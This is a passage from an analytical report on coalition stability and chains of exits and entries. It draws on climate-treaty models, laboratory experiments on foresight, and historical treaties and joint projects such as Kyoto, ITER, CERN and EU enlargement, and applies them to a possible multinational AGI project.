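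That figure makes cooperation look broader than it is. By the study's payoffs, the two coalitions secure only about 28 per cent of the possible gain. The second contributes very little, and neither includes Western Europe or the former Soviet Union. Three coalitions that pass the static test could also coexist and would secure about 17 per cent. *On the farsightedly and myopically stable international environmental agreements* (2018), a later article on the same model, predicts that real coalitions will be between the static and farsighted ones in size.

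Foresight does not increase the size of the largest single coalition in this model, which has seven regions under the static test and six under the farsighted one. But the coalition of seven would cut emissions by only about 0.3 million tonnes of carbon more than no coalition, compared with about 296 million tonnes for the farsighted six. The region of Japan and South Korea, a member of the seven, benefits from joining because the others must then take its losses into account and cut less. A state that feared a joint AGI project might similarly join to restrain it from within.

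The farsighted coalitions are limited because every member must profit without receiving payments. When regions maximise their combined payoff, those that can cut emissions most cheaply make most of the cuts. If they also benefit little from slower warming, they end up worse off than with no agreement, as the former Soviet Union did in Eyckmans's model. A joint AGI project could have the same difficulty with a state that supplied most of the chips but expected only a small share of the benefits.

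The farsighted result also relies on Osmani's Assumption 4, which rules out free-riding. Osmani argues that if one region left to free-ride, others would learn of it and follow, until everyone was worse off. A farsighted region would expect this and stay. The evidence that others would follow comes from experiments on people, and Osmani notes that evidence about countries would have been preferable. The algorithm never checks whether a region could gain by free-riding, so the study assumes the chain of exits instead of deriving it from the payoffs.

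The assumption can be checked against the published data. If the other five members stayed, each of the six would gain between $19 million and $111 million for the year by leaving. Southeast Asia would gain the most. If it left, South America would gain by leaving too, and then so would sub-Saharan Africa. The next table shows how much better or worse off Southeast Asia would be than in the coalition of six, depending on where the exits stopped.

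| Members left in the coalition | Southeast Asia's gain from having left ($ million) |
|---|---|
| United States, China, North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa, South America | 111 |
| United States, China, North Africa, sub-Saharan Africa | 95 |
| United States, China, North Africa | 51 |
| United States, China | 16 |
| None | −60 |

The exits stop once only the United States, China and North Africa remain, because none of the three would gain by leaving. Southeast Asia ends up $51 million better off than inside the coalition of six. It would lose by leaving if China also left early, but China has no reason to leave once the smaller regions have gone. Other regions would therefore follow Southeast Asia, consistent with Assumption 4, but too few to make its exit unprofitable. The coalition of six is thus unstable by the kind of test that Eyckmans used.

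### What one more state can change

Vosooghi and colleagues derive the reactions to a state that stays out by using the recursion described earlier for sequential bargaining. Their simplest version has identical countries that burn only oil and gas and are almost perfectly patient. Suppose that N countries would split into k coalitions if they did not all sign together, and that the smallest of these would have m₁ members. All N sign if

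ln(N/m₁) < k − 1

where ln is the natural logarithm. The left side is what a member of the smallest coalition gains from being able to emit more. It would emit N/m₁ times as much as under full cooperation. The right side is the harm from higher world emissions. In this version, a country's emissions are inversely proportional to the size of its coalition, so every coalition emits the same total amount whatever its size. If the countries split into k coalitions, world emissions are therefore k times as high as under full cooperation.

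For seven states, the earlier steps of the recursion show that all the states sign when there are one, two or four of them. If one of the seven stayed out, the other six would split into groups of four and two, making three coalitions in total. In the condition, the harm would then be 2 and the gain would be ln 7, or about 1.95. Because the harm is slightly greater, all seven sign.

With eight states, one that stays out can rely on the other seven to sign together. There would be only two coalitions, so the condition compares ln 8, about 2.08, with 1. The gain is more than twice the harm, so one state stays out. World emissions are then double what they would be under full cooperation, because the lone state emits as much as the other seven combined.

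Repeating these steps shows that all countries sign when their number is 1, 2, 4, 7, 13, 24, 44, 79, 146 and so on. Vosooghi and colleagues use 195 as the number of countries in the world. Because 195 is not in the sequence, the countries split into coalitions of 146, 44 and 4, with one country alone. Their combined emissions are four times those of a grand coalition, compared with 195 times if every country acted separately. Under the static test, the largest coalition would have two members, which would barely reduce emissions.

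Vosooghi and colleagues then solved two calibrated versions numerically. One treats oil and gas, coal, and green energy separately, while the other combines all fossil fuels. They ran each version with discount rates of 0.1 and 1.5 per cent a year. The last column of the table gives the average carbon price as a share of the price under full cooperation.

| Version | Discount rate | Seven states | Eight states | 195 countries | Carbon price |
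|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oil and gas only | close to 0 | all join | 7, 1 | 146, 44, 4, 1 | 61% |
| Three energy sources | 0.1% | 4, 2, 1 | all join | 177, 15, 2, 1 | 83% |
| Combined fossil fuels | 0.1% | 4, 2, 1 | all join | 168, 27 | 76% |
| Three energy sources | 1.5% | 4, 1, 1, 1 | 4, 4 | 64, 64, 64, 1, 1, 1 | 32% |
| Combined fossil fuels | 1.5% | 5, 1, 1 | 5, 1, 1, 1 | 125, 25, 25, 5, 5, 5, 5 | 45% |

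When states are very patient, the calibrated versions reverse the result for small groups, so that a group of eight now cooperates fully but a group of seven does not. At the higher discount rate, neither group cooperates fully. The exact number of states that can cooperate is therefore unreliable. Foresight still produces much larger coalitions than the static test, which allows at most two members in every calibrated case. With 195 countries, a coalition of two would bring the average carbon price to only about 0.5 per cent of the price under full cooperation.

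### Patience, binding agreements and unequal damage

The simple condition and its sequence of numbers hold only when states are almost perfectly patient. The finding that differences in fossil-fuel reserves do not affect coalition sizes also holds only in that case. Large coalitions can also form at a discount rate of 1.5 per cent, but they achieve less of the possible cooperation.

All five versions assume binding agreements, as Bloch's game does. Vosooghi and colleagues allow renegotiation in the simplest version, but the existing members must approve any change. So a member of the group of 146 cannot leave and wait to see who follows, as the former Soviet Union can in Eyckmans's model. The simulations show which coalitions states would choose if they knew they would be bound by them. The result would apply to a joint AGI project only if members gave up something they could not easily take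 back, such as separate control of their computing power.

The calibration also leaves out differences in how much warming harms each country, the kind of inequality that causes the most trouble in the other studies. It divides the world economy into equal countries that are equally sensitive to warming. Vosooghi and colleagues tested one country with twice the capital, productivity and fossil-fuel reserves of the others, but did not vary how much damage countries suffer. In FUND, the effect of cutting emissions by a tonne ranges across regions from a gain of $4.36 to a loss of $1.42. Lessmann and colleagues find that estimates of regional damage differ widely between models and strongly affect which regions want to stay in a coalition.

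This explains much of the gap between a coalition of 146 countries and the small or fragile coalitions in the regional studies. Identical countries all prefer full cooperation to no agreement, so each has something to lose if others react to its decision by cooperating less. When regions are unequal, some may not prefer full cooperation and so may lack this reason to stay. Payments can give them one, but neither Vosooghi and colleagues nor Osmani and Tol allow payments. Eyckmans's permit trading shows that payments on the wrong terms can drive out a different member.

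A calibrated model of a joint AGI project would need estimates of what each state could contribute and what it would gain or lose inside and outside the project. Those estimates would be far rougher than those for climate, where differences of about 0.01 per cent can decide whether a region stays in a coalition. They might still be good enough to identify states that would prefer no project at all, and so could not be kept in by the threat that the project would collapse if they left.

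## Laboratory experiments on foresight and joining

The climate simulations relied on assumptions about how governments would react if a state left. In a laboratory, researchers can set the payoffs and watch how people react. In some experiments, participants build a network link by link, which tests foresight directly. In others, participants decide whether to join an agreement to pay for a public good.

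### A game that separates myopic from farsighted players

Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues (2016), in *Limited farsightedness in network formation*, designed a game in which myopic and farsighted players should end up with different networks. Mantovani (2012) describes the experiment in detail in *Essays in Forward Looking Behavior in Strategic Interactions*. The 288 students played in 72 groups of four, and each group began with no links between its members. At each stage a computer randomly picked two players, who could form a link if both agreed. If they were already linked, either could cut the link. The game usually ended when nobody wanted further changes, and players' pay depended only on the final network. Each group played three times.

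With no links, each player earned 20 points. The first link reduced the two players who formed it to 2 points each and raised the other two to 26 each, so myopic players would never form it. The remaining payoffs differed between three versions of the game, which changed the network that farsighted players should reach.

| Version | Network predicted for farsighted players | Points | Groups that ended there in the last game | Groups that ended with no links in the last game |
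|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (36 groups) | all four linked to one another | 40 each | about 70% | under 20% |
| 2 (18 groups) | three linked to one another, one left out | 47 each, and 20 for the outsider | about 70% | under 20% |
| 3 (18 groups) | a line of four | 48 at each end, 26 for each in the middle | about 20% | about 50% |

The first two versions are strong evidence against pure myopia, because most groups accepted an early loss to reach a better network. The third is evidence against perfect foresight, because groups formed a line 42 times but ended the game with one only 10 times. In the second version, groups ended the game with the predicted triangle 29 of the 55 times they formed it.

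The line was fragile because a player in the middle, who earned 26, could hope to move to an end and earn 48. The player would cut a link, and two others would then form a new one that restored the line. But once the line was broken, other players could make different changes, and many groups ended up with no links again. Players who look only a little way ahead can therefore break up an arrangement that they would keep if they looked further.

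### How many steps people look ahead

Mantovani also compared individual choices with what players would do if they looked one, two, three or more moves ahead, counting their own move as the first. For most of the game, a little over 60 per cent of choices fitted a horizon of one move. Allowing for a second move raised the share by about 15 percentage points and a third by about 10, while longer horizons added little. The comparison is somewhat biased towards longer horizons, because they allow more changes to a network to count as farsighted. Overall, Mantovani estimated that players had a horizon of about two steps.

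The thesis puts most people's limit at two to four steps across three quite different experiments. In one of the other experiments, two players took turns adding to a running total, and whoever reached the target number won a prize. When Mantovani added a smaller prize along the way, most players worked out how to win it before they worked out how to win the main one.

Looking two steps ahead would not be enough to hold together the coalition of eight in the ten-state example, because a member that left would be worse off only after the third exit, counting its own. Two steps would be enough for a coalition of five, where one further exit makes the leaver worse off, and for state C in the chain of entries.

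Differences between people also matter, because a link needs the consent of both players. *Myopic or farsighted?* (Kirchsteiger, Mantovani and colleagues, 2011) studied the 36 groups that played the first version. It classed about three-quarters of the students as farsighted and 8 per cent as myopic. Groups that ended with no links had only 1.3 myopic members on average, and the paper concludes that one myopic member can be enough to hold a group back.

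That classification counted players as farsighted if they began by accepting every link, but someone who simply liked to cooperate would also do that. The other two versions help to rule out this explanation. Players who accepted every link would have ended up fully linked in all three versions, and this paid 40 each in all of them. But groups became fully linked 65 times in the first version and only three times in each of the others.

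Foresight may also be harder in larger groups. Carrillo and Gaduh, in *The Strategic Formation of Networks*, ran a similar experiment with six players and found that a high share of choices were myopically rational. Groups tended to settle on a myopically stable network if one existed, and did not settle if none did. In computer simulations reported in *How Farsightedness Affects Network Formation* (2014), limited foresight helped players reach an efficient network, but only when the network was small.

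### Foresight against an immediate gain

In those four-player games, every network that was stable for farsighted players was also stable for myopic players once they reached it. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan (2019), in *Myopic and farsighted stability in network formation games*, tested whether foresight alone could keep a network stable. Their 144 participants played in groups of three for 20 rounds of 30 seconds each. They could change their links at any time and earned points every second.

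The experiment had two games, which differed only in what players earned when there were two links. In both games, each player earned 22 if all three were linked to each other. If only two were linked, those two earned 30 each and the third earned 6, much as two states might share a technology and leave a third behind.

In the first game, either partner in a pair could raise its payoff from 30 to 32 by also linking with the outsider. But the other two players would then have 17 each and would gain by linking with each other, which would leave everyone with 22. A farsighted partner would therefore not form the link with the outsider that a myopic partner would.

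In the second game, linking with the outsider cut a partner's payoff to 18, so a pair needed no foresight to stay exclusive. Foresight mattered when all three players were linked. A player who cut one link would get 24 at first, and then either 30 or 6, depending on whom the next player dropped. Only a cautious player would keep both links. The table shows how often each kind of network survived from one second to the next.

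| Network | First game | Second game |
|---|---|---|
| One pair linked | 68% (stable only with foresight) | 89% (stable without foresight) |
| Two links | 45% | 52% |
| All three linked | 92% (stable without foresight) | 79% (stable only with cautious foresight) |

Networks that depended on foresight were more likely to survive than to break up, and some lasted a whole round. But they were less stable than networks that also suited players' immediate interests. In the first game, foresight also kept the group small by stopping a partner from admitting the outsider. States that shared an advantage in AGI might exclude others for the same reason.

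With practice, the survival rate of pairs in the first game rose from 63 per cent in the first ten rounds to 74 per cent in the last ten. Jandoc (2016), in *Power, Sharing Rules, and Stability in Coalition Formation*, studied a game where the most powerful coalition wins a prize and divides it, and also found that players learned to act more strategically over time. Governments would have much less chance to learn this way, since they might negotiate a joint AGI project only once.

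### Joining an agreement to provide a public good

Kosfeld, Okada and Riedl (2009), in *Institution Formation in Public Goods Games*, let players set up an institution that would punish free-riding among its members. Groups formed such institutions, which raised cooperation, but they did not always succeed. Detemple and Kosfeld (2025), in *The detrimental effect of group size on institution formation*, repeated the experiment with 308 students in groups of four, eight or twelve, who played 20 rounds with the same partners.

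Each player received 10 points per round. The experimenters multiplied every point contributed to a common project by 2.4 and divided the result equally among the whole group. Players first said whether they were willing to commit all 10 points. Those who were willing then learned how many others had volunteered, and voted on the agreement. If they all voted yes, each had to contribute 10 points and pay a fee of 1. A single no vote cancelled the agreement for that round.

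In a group of four, each player earns 23 if all commit and 10 if nobody contributes. If three commit, they earn 17 each and the outsider earns 28. If two commit, they earn 11 each and the outsiders earn 22 each. Players who care only about money should form a coalition of two. Either member would lose by staying out, because the other would then reject the agreement. A member of a larger coalition would gain by staying out if the rest went ahead. In larger groups, the predicted coalition is also half the players.

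| | Groups of 4 | Groups of 8 | Groups of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted coalition | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Average share of the group in agreements that formed | 83% | 90% | 77% |
| Rounds in which an agreement formed | 39% | 15% | 11% |
| Proposed agreements that included everyone | 37% | 12% | 2% |
| Proposals with at least three-quarters of the group, but not all, that failed | 56% | 89% | 87% |
| Average contribution, out of 10 | 6.0 | 3.2 | 2.4 |

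The agreements that formed were much larger than predicted, but few formed in groups of eight or twelve. Most players were willing to accept one free-rider. When only one player stayed out, 76 per cent of the volunteers in groups of four voted yes. If three people vote independently with that probability, all three agree 44 per cent of the time, and 44 per cent of such agreements passed. In groups of twelve, 90 per cent voted yes, but all eleven volunteers had to agree. The same calculation predicts that 31 per cent of these agreements would pass, close to the actual 28 per cent.

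Changing the voting rule may not solve this. In *Public-Goods Games with Endogenous Institution-Formation*, replacing unanimity with a plurality vote made players less likely to propose an agreement but more likely to pass the ones they proposed. These effects cancelled out, and contributions did not change significantly. Asking less of members may not help either. Detemple and Kosfeld cite a 2014 experiment by Dannenberg and others in which groups of ten could choose a lower level of commitment, but did no better than groups with full contributions.

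The static prediction is more accurate under the rule used in the ten-state example, where members take full account of one another's benefits. Dannenberg, Lange and Sturm found in *On the Formation of Coalitions to Provide Public Goods* that only a few players formed a coalition under this rule, as the theory predicts.

Timing may help explain why the minimum-participation rules described earlier did much better in experiments. Players set those minimums before anyone joined, whereas Detemple and Kosfeld's participants voted already knowing that somebody would free-ride on them. Their participants also volunteered simultaneously, while players in the four-player network games acted in turn, but the games differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of order.

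### Foresight or fairness

A volunteer who rejects an agreement of three players out of four gives up 17 points for a likely 10. The volunteer may think it unfair that the outsider would get 28, or may be acting with foresight, since a rejection might persuade the outsider to join in the next round. Kováč and Schmidt's model of suspended talks relies on the same kind of foresight.

The payoffs suggest that holding out is more worthwhile in groups of four than in groups of eight. In groups of four, a player who had stayed out joined in the next round 45 per cent of the time after such a rejection. Each volunteer loses 7 points from the rejection if nobody contributes in the meantime, but gains 6 points in every later round if the last player joins. On average, volunteers would recover the loss from one attempt after about three rounds, provided that the full agreement then passes and lasts.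 In groups of eight, the loss is 10 points, the gain is 3 points per round, and outsiders changed their minds 28 per cent of the time. Recovering the loss would take about twelve rounds, which is more than half the game.

Fairness therefore seems the better explanation in larger groups. About 20 per cent of participants always voted against agreements that covered most but not all of the group, but almost always accepted one that included everybody. Detemple and Kosfeld found that these people were less likely than others to overestimate how many would volunteer, so optimism doesn't seem to explain why they held out for full membership. The chance that a group contained at least one of them rose from 42 per cent with four players to 90 per cent with twelve. Their votes help to explain why few agreements survived and why those that did were large.

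Fairness explains much less in the network experiments. In the second version of Kirchsteiger and colleagues' experiment, one network paid one player less than half as much as the other three, yet groups ended up in it about as often as they reached the equal network in the first version. Teteryatnikova and Tremewan tested whether the fully linked network lasted because it paid everyone equally, and found no significant effect.

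The distinction would matter in negotiations over a joint AGI project. A government might refuse to sign without a rival because it expected the rival to give in, or because it thought letting the rival free-ride was unfair. A government with the strategic motive should sign once it saw that the rival would not join. One that objected to the unfairness might still refuse, even if a smaller project would leave it better off.

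### From students to governments

The stakes in these experiments were small. Students in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment earned an average of €11.63 for about an hour, and those in Mantovani's earned €16.10 for 90 minutes. A government deciding whether to join an AGI project would have far more at stake and could pay analysts to work through the consequences, so it might look further ahead than the students did.

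But the students knew the exact payoff of every outcome, and governments would not. Another of Mantovani's experiments shows that the way players receive this information can also matter. Two players took turns to stop or continue, and whoever stopped earned four times as much as the other. The total grew each round, but a player who reasoned back from the end would stop early. Players continued for significantly longer when they had a formula for the payoffs instead of a diagram showing every payoff. If a small change in presentation can weaken foresight, having only rough guesses about the value of AGI could weaken it further.

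Participants in Detemple and Kosfeld's experiment were also anonymous and could not talk to one another, while governments can bargain for years, make side payments and put pressure on those that stay out. A review of two decades of experiments, *The choice of institutions to solve cooperation problems* (2019), found that almost all institutions improved cooperation when players adopted them, but that players did not always adopt them. Detemple and Kosfeld point to field research in which groups of 60 to 80 households were the most successful at organising collective action, and they leave open how such groups overcome the problems that eight students could not overcome in the laboratory.

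## The record of treaties and joint projects

In a laboratory, researchers can see who moved first and can set the payoffs so that each move affects the other players, but they have no such control over historical cases. If two states leave a treaty within a year of each other, the first exit may have caused the second, or both states may have reacted to the same recession, election or change of rules.

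The International Whaling Commission agreed to a moratorium on whaling in 1982, and Canada and some other countries left that year. Iceland left in 1992 and Japan in 2018. *Why do Countries Walk Away from International Organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2026) attributes these exits to a shared grievance. The moratorium frustrated each whaling state directly, so none needed another's exit as a reason to leave.

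It is more plausible that one state's move influenced another's when the first move changed what the second state stood to gain. The best evidence comes from cases where something blocked the first move and the second state then changed its plans, but such cases are rare.

In farsighted models, a state may stay because it expects others to leave if it does, so no chain of exits occurs. Few such chains in the record could therefore mean either that states ignore one another's exits or that they expect strong reactions and avoid triggering them.

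### How often exits spread

Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas searched media reports and archives for withdrawals from formal, treaty-based organisations. They found 387 between 1914 and 2022, or three to four a year across all countries and organisations. They conclude that one exit does not usually prompt others, because most exits involve one state's dissatisfaction with one organisation. When exits do cluster, it is more often because a single country leaves several bodies at once, as Canada did after an austerity budget in the early 2010s.

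This seems to conflict with the same researchers' 2019 statistical study, which covered 493 organisations and about 200 withdrawals since 1945. The study tested domestic politics, the features of each organisation and relations between states as explanations. *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?* (von Borzyskowski and Vabulas, 2024) summarises its finding that contagion and diverging preferences were among the main drivers of withdrawal, while nationalism was not. The 2026 brief describes contagion more narrowly, as other states becoming more likely to leave after an economically or politically powerful state does.

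Both findings can be true because withdrawals are rare. Suppose that each of an organisation's 50 members has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaving in any year, and that one exit triples this chance for the other 49. The probability that at least one of them leaves within a year rises from about 5 per cent to about 14 per cent. This is strong contagion, but after most exits no other member would leave within a year.

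The 2024 article examines whether exits destroy organisations, using data on 532 of them from 1909 onwards. Its method, survival analysis, estimates how an event changes the risk that an organisation will end in a given period. Withdrawals in general did not raise this risk, and even exits by several members were not strongly associated with it. The exit of a founding member did raise it, but the exit of an economically powerful member was associated with a better chance of survival, often because the organisation reformed or the state rejoined.

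We can learn little from these results about how far membership shrinks. By the article's definition, an organisation survives as long as it has at least three member states, holds a plenary meeting once in ten years and keeps its secretariat. The League of Nations therefore counts as alive until it dissolved in 1946, although its membership had fallen from 58 to 23 by then. In the farsighted models, too, a chain of exits usually stops at a smaller stable coalition, not at zero. The article also treats a statistically insignificant result as support for its claim that withdrawals do no general harm, but having too few cases could produce the same result.

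The founders of a joint AGI project would probably include its most powerful members, so the article's two findings about important members have opposite implications for it. Heinkelmann-Wild (2021), in *After Exit*, likewise notes that some multilateral institutions have decayed after an American withdrawal while others have coped. The remaining members' response may explain part of the difference. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas think an organisation's chances are good if those members unite and settle their differences, but warn of a crisis if they do not and the departing state stays away.

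About half of the states that withdraw from an international organisation later rejoin it, and by some calculations governments carry out only about 10 per cent of their threats to leave. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas therefore interpret withdrawal mainly as a way to bargain for changes. The United States threatened to leave the Universal Postal Union in 2018, negotiated lower costs for itself and withdrew the threat before the waiting period ended. Heitzig's proof of lasting cooperation does not rule out a similar tactic, in which a member leaves in order to return on better terms.

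### Exits that may have drawn others

The UN Industrial Development Organization is the strongest candidate for a chain of exits. Britain and Lithuania left in 2012, and New Zealand left a year later. France, Portugal, Belgium, Denmark, Greece and Slovakia had also left by the end of 2017. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas call this a virtual domino effect. They suggest that a leading state's exit may reduce the benefits of membership or make it harder for the others to act together.

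Budget cuts could also explain much of this sequence of exits. Seven of the eight followers belonged to the European Union, and most European governments were looking for savings in those years. Britain had also published a review of its aid spending in 2011, which other donors could read, that judged the organisation poor value for money. Britain's exit may therefore have influenced them by giving them information about the organisation, without changing the value of membership.

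Israel's exit from UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, is easier to connect to another country's earlier decision. In October 2017 the United States announced that it would leave, citing bias against Israel among its reasons, and Israel announced its own exit the same day. Israel already had the grievance, but the American decision almost certainly determined the timing. No general exodus followed, and the United States returned in 2023. It has since announced that it will leave for a third time at the end of 2026.

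States can also leave as a group. Mali, Burkina Faso and Niger withdrew from the West African bloc ECOWAS after it suspended them over military coups, and they formed their own alliance. Their joint exit fits models in which several states move together better than models in which states leave one after another. Eastern European governments also left several UN bodies between 1949 and 1952, when they were forming their own regional organisations under Soviet leadership.

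The aftermath of one country's exit can discourage others from leaving. Walter's *Brexit Domino?* finds that voters become more willing to support withdrawal when another country's exit goes well and less willing when it goes badly. Britain's 2016 referendum raised fears that the European Union would collapse, but popular support for integration rose in other member states and none of them left.

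The remaining states may even cooperate more closely after one leaves, which the ten-state example does not allow for. A state that leaves is often an outlier whose objections had held the others back. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas suggest that the World Health Organization's members might not have agreed on a binding pandemic treaty if the United States had still been taking part in the negotiations. Members of an AGI project might similarly find it easier to agree on strict safety rules after a reluctant state had left, though the rules would not cover that state.

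### The Kyoto Protocol without the United States

The United States signed the Kyoto Protocol in 1998, but President George W. Bush rejected it in March 2001 and the country never ratified it. Although this was a refusal to join rather than an exit, the other states had negotiated their targets expecting the United States to take part, so they faced much the same decision as after an exit.

In Eyckmans's model of the Kyoto Protocol without permit trading, an American exit leads the former Soviet Union to leave, then Japan, which ends the agreement. In reality, the European Union and Japan ratified in the first half of 2002 and Canada in December. Russia followed in November 2004, and the treaty came into force in February 2005.

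The remaining states responded at meetings in Bonn and Marrakesh in 2001 by giving Canada, Japan and Russia generous credit for carbon absorbed by forests, which made their targets easier to meet. Russia also had little reason to fear the costs, because its emissions had fallen so far since 1990 that it expected to have spare permits to sell. Eyckmans's payoffs therefore did not fit Russia, but the case does not show whether Russia looked ahead.

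The Kyoto Protocol's minimum-participation clause required ratification by at least 55 countries, including industrialised countries that produced at least 55 per cent of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States accounted for about 36 per cent of those emissions and Russia for about 17 per cent, so the treaty could not take effect without at least one of them. When the United States refused to ratify, each remaining state became more important, and Russia gained a veto and a reason to bargain over its entry.

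Canada gave notice of withdrawal from the Kyoto Protocol in December 2011, ten years after the United States rejected it, and left a year later. Its environment minister argued that a treaty that did not cover the United States and China could not work. This suggests that the American decision influenced Canada's, but Canada's emissions were also far above its target, which gave its government a reason to blame countries the treaty did not cover. Japan and Russia had already refused to accept new targets for the period after 2012. All three countries were facing the end of the same commitment period, so their decisions could look connected even if none had affected the others.

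The Paris Agreement, which replaced Kyoto's approach, lets each country set its own target. When the first American withdrawal took effect in November 2020, no other state followed, because the others had little to gain by leaving. The United States rejoined three months later.

### Two shared research projects

ITER, an experimental fusion reactor under construction in France, resembles a joint AGI project more closely than a climate treaty does. Its members share the cost of a very large machine and the knowledge it produces. The European Union, Japan, Russia and the United States began designing it together in 1992. The United States left in 1999 after Congress stopped funding the project.

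The other three stayed and redesigned the reactor to cost about half as much. In early 2003 the United States announced its return and joined the negotiations at the same time as China. South Korea joined later that year and India in 2005. All seven signed the ITER agreement in November 2006.

In this sequence, each new member may have made the project worth joining for the next, as in the threshold model described earlier. The arrival of the United States and China did make the project more likely to go ahead. But the cheaper design was available to everyone, and all of the newcomers also had their own reasons to want fusion research, so we can't tell from the dates which of these explanations is right.

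The American exit did not cause a collapse, and it may have helped the United States, which avoided several years of design costs and returned to a cheaper project. The final agreement makes such an exit harder. No member could withdraw during the first ten years, and the European Union, as host, cannot withdraw at all. A member that leaves must still pay its share of the construction costs. In the farsighted models, an early gain tempts an impatient state to leave, and these terms remove most of that gain.

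A state can remain a member of a joint project without paying its share on time. Congress cut the American contribution to the ITER fusion project for 2008 to almost nothing, but the United States remained a member. Counts of withdrawals therefore miss some of the ways a state can stop cooperating, and an AGI project would need to track contributions of chips, staff and data as well as formal membership.

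CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, had twelve founding members in 1954. Spain joined in 1961, left in 1969, mainly because of the cost, and returned in 1983. No other member followed it. Spain paid only a small share of the budget, so its departure hardly changed what the laboratory was worth to the others. Even members that reacted strongly to one another's decisions would have had little reason to leave.

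Britain, a larger member of CERN than Spain, also hesitated at about the same time. In 1968 it announced that it would not help pay for the laboratory's next accelerator. Most of the other members continued with the plan, and by the end of 1970 a cheaper design that used the existing site had persuaded Britain to take part. Spain and Britain faced the same rising costs, which are enough to explain why both hesitated.

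### Trade blocs and chains of entries

The best evidence that states react to one another concerns their decisions to join agreements. Richard Baldwin proposed the domino theory of regionalism in 1993 to explain why trade blocs grow. When two countries remove tariffs on each other's goods, exporters in a third country lose sales to rivals who no longer pay the tariff, so they press their government to join the bloc. If it joins, exporters in the countries still outside lose more sales and press their own governments harder.

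This is a negative spillover. The theory also assumes that firms lobby harder against losses than for gains. New competitors would soon eliminate any extra profit, whereas firms that have already paid to enter a market can benefit from lobbying to restore lost profits.

Western Europe's history fits this account well. Britain's prime minister announced on 31 July 1961 that Britain would apply to join the European Economic Community. Ireland, which sent most of its exports to Britain, applied that day, and Denmark applied in August. In January 1963 the French president, Charles de Gaulle, vetoed British entry. He then suggested to the Danish prime minister that Denmark could join alone, but Denmark declined. The Irish application lapsed too. All three joined in 1973.

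Denmark's refusal is unusually good evidence because Denmark had the same general reasons to join before and after the veto, and it had an offer of entry without Britain. Only Britain's prospects had changed. France's objection to Britain also kept out two other applicants, which shows how exclusive membership can stop a chain.

The next wave of applications is harder to interpret because either of two changes could have produced it. The Community's plan for a single market by 1992 threatened exporters in neighbouring countries, and Austria, Sweden, Finland, Norway and Switzerland all applied to join between 1989 and 1992. But the Soviet Union was weakening in the same years and collapsed in 1991, which made membership easier for neutral states such as Finland and Austria.

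Governments tried to use a domino effect when they scheduled the 1994 referendums on EU membership, expecting one country's decision to join to influence the next. Finland, where support was strong, voted first, followed by Sweden and then Norway, where opposition was greatest. Finland and Sweden voted to join, but 52 per cent of Norwegians voted against.

Baldwin and Jaimovich (2010), in *Are Free Trade Agreements Contagious?*, tested the theory on 113 countries between 1977 and 2005. They asked whether a country became more likely to sign a trade agreement with a partner after that partner had signed one with the country's export rivals. Their index measures how exposed the country is by multiplying two shares:

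exposure = (share of the country's exports that go to the partner) × (share of the partner's imports that come from the rival)

If a country sends 30 per cent of its exports to a partner that buys 20 per cent of its imports from a rival, an agreement between the partner and the rival adds 0.06 to the index, before scaling. If the country sends only 5 per cent of its exports to the partner, the agreement adds 0.01.

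An increase of one standard deviation in the index raised the odds of a new agreement by 43 per cent. Country pairs made a new agreement in only about 0.7 per cent of yearly observations, so the increase would bring the probability to still only about 1 per cent. Each further rise in exposure had a smaller effect.

Baldwin and Jaimovich tried to separate influence from shared causes by using only agreements from earlier years, holding the trade shares fixed so that new agreements could not alter them, and controlling for distance, economic size and political similarity. The effect disappeared when they replaced the real trade shares with random ones. A general fashion for trade agreements would not produce that pattern, but a shared shock that followed the same trade links still could, such as an economic reform that spread among close trading partners.

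Other tests broadly agree. *Interdependent preferential trade agreement memberships* (Egger and Larch, 2008) used data on 145 countries from 1955 to 2005 and found that existing agreements make a new one between two countries more likely. Baldwin and Jaimovich also review an earlier test on the European Union, which found that estimated losses to outsiders tended to rise sharply just before the Union admitted new members. They warn that cause and effect were hard to separate in a later study of this kind, because the decision to join also affects trade.

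Most of this evidence concerns separate agreements between pairs of countries, so it does not show that one coalition will keep growing. It can also be explained without much foresight, because exporters complain after they lose sales and their government then responds. Ireland's application is better evidence of foresight, because it came before Britain had formally applied.

### The Montreal Protocol

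Environmental treaties could encourage states either to stay out or to join. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limits chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. These limits protect everyone, whether or not their government has ratified the protocol, so states have a reason to wait for others to act. But the protocol also restricts trade in those chemicals with states outside it, so staying out becomes a greater disadvantage as the membership grows.

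*Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner 2016) developed a method for telling such effects apart. In its model, governments decide in every period whether to join a treaty, and the net benefit of membership rises over time, so many would eventually join even if they ignored one another. The treaty forms faster than this trend alone would predict if each entry makes membership more attractive to the rest, and more slowly if each entry makes free-riding more attractive. Wagner uses ratification dates to estimate the direction and strength of governments' influence on one another for the Montreal Protocol, Europe's trade agreements and Germany's bilateral investment treaties.

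A method like this is necessary because the dates on which countries joined don't show whether governments influenced one another or responded to a common trend. The Montreal Protocol came into force in January 1989, and every UN member state eventually joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992, when each new member left fewer countries to trade with outside the treaty. But members had also agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help developing countries comply, and substitutes for the chemicals were becoming easier to obtain. Both the fund and the substitutes would have encouraged countries to join even if no government had cared who else had ratified. Wagner's method can distinguish influence from such a trend only if the model describes the trend correctly.

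The trade restrictions are the feature most relevant to AGI. A project that shared chips or models only with its members could give outsiders a similar reason to join, though its founders would have to be willing to admit them.

### The AI groupings now forming

Governments have begun to form coalitions around AI, but the members of those described here have not agreed to pool researchers and computing power to build AGI or any other shared system. These coalitions still show which states are willing to join together, and on what terms.

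| Grouping | Signatories | What they signed |
|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 7 in December 2025, and 24 members by June 2026 | a declaration on secure supply chains for AI |
| Joint statement on AI opportunity | 35 by June 2026 | a statement of shared policy |
| World AI Cooperation Organisation | 29 in July 2026 | an agreement to establish the organisation |
| San Francisco Declaration | 10 by early December 2026 | a further declaration on AI supply chains, within Pax Silica |

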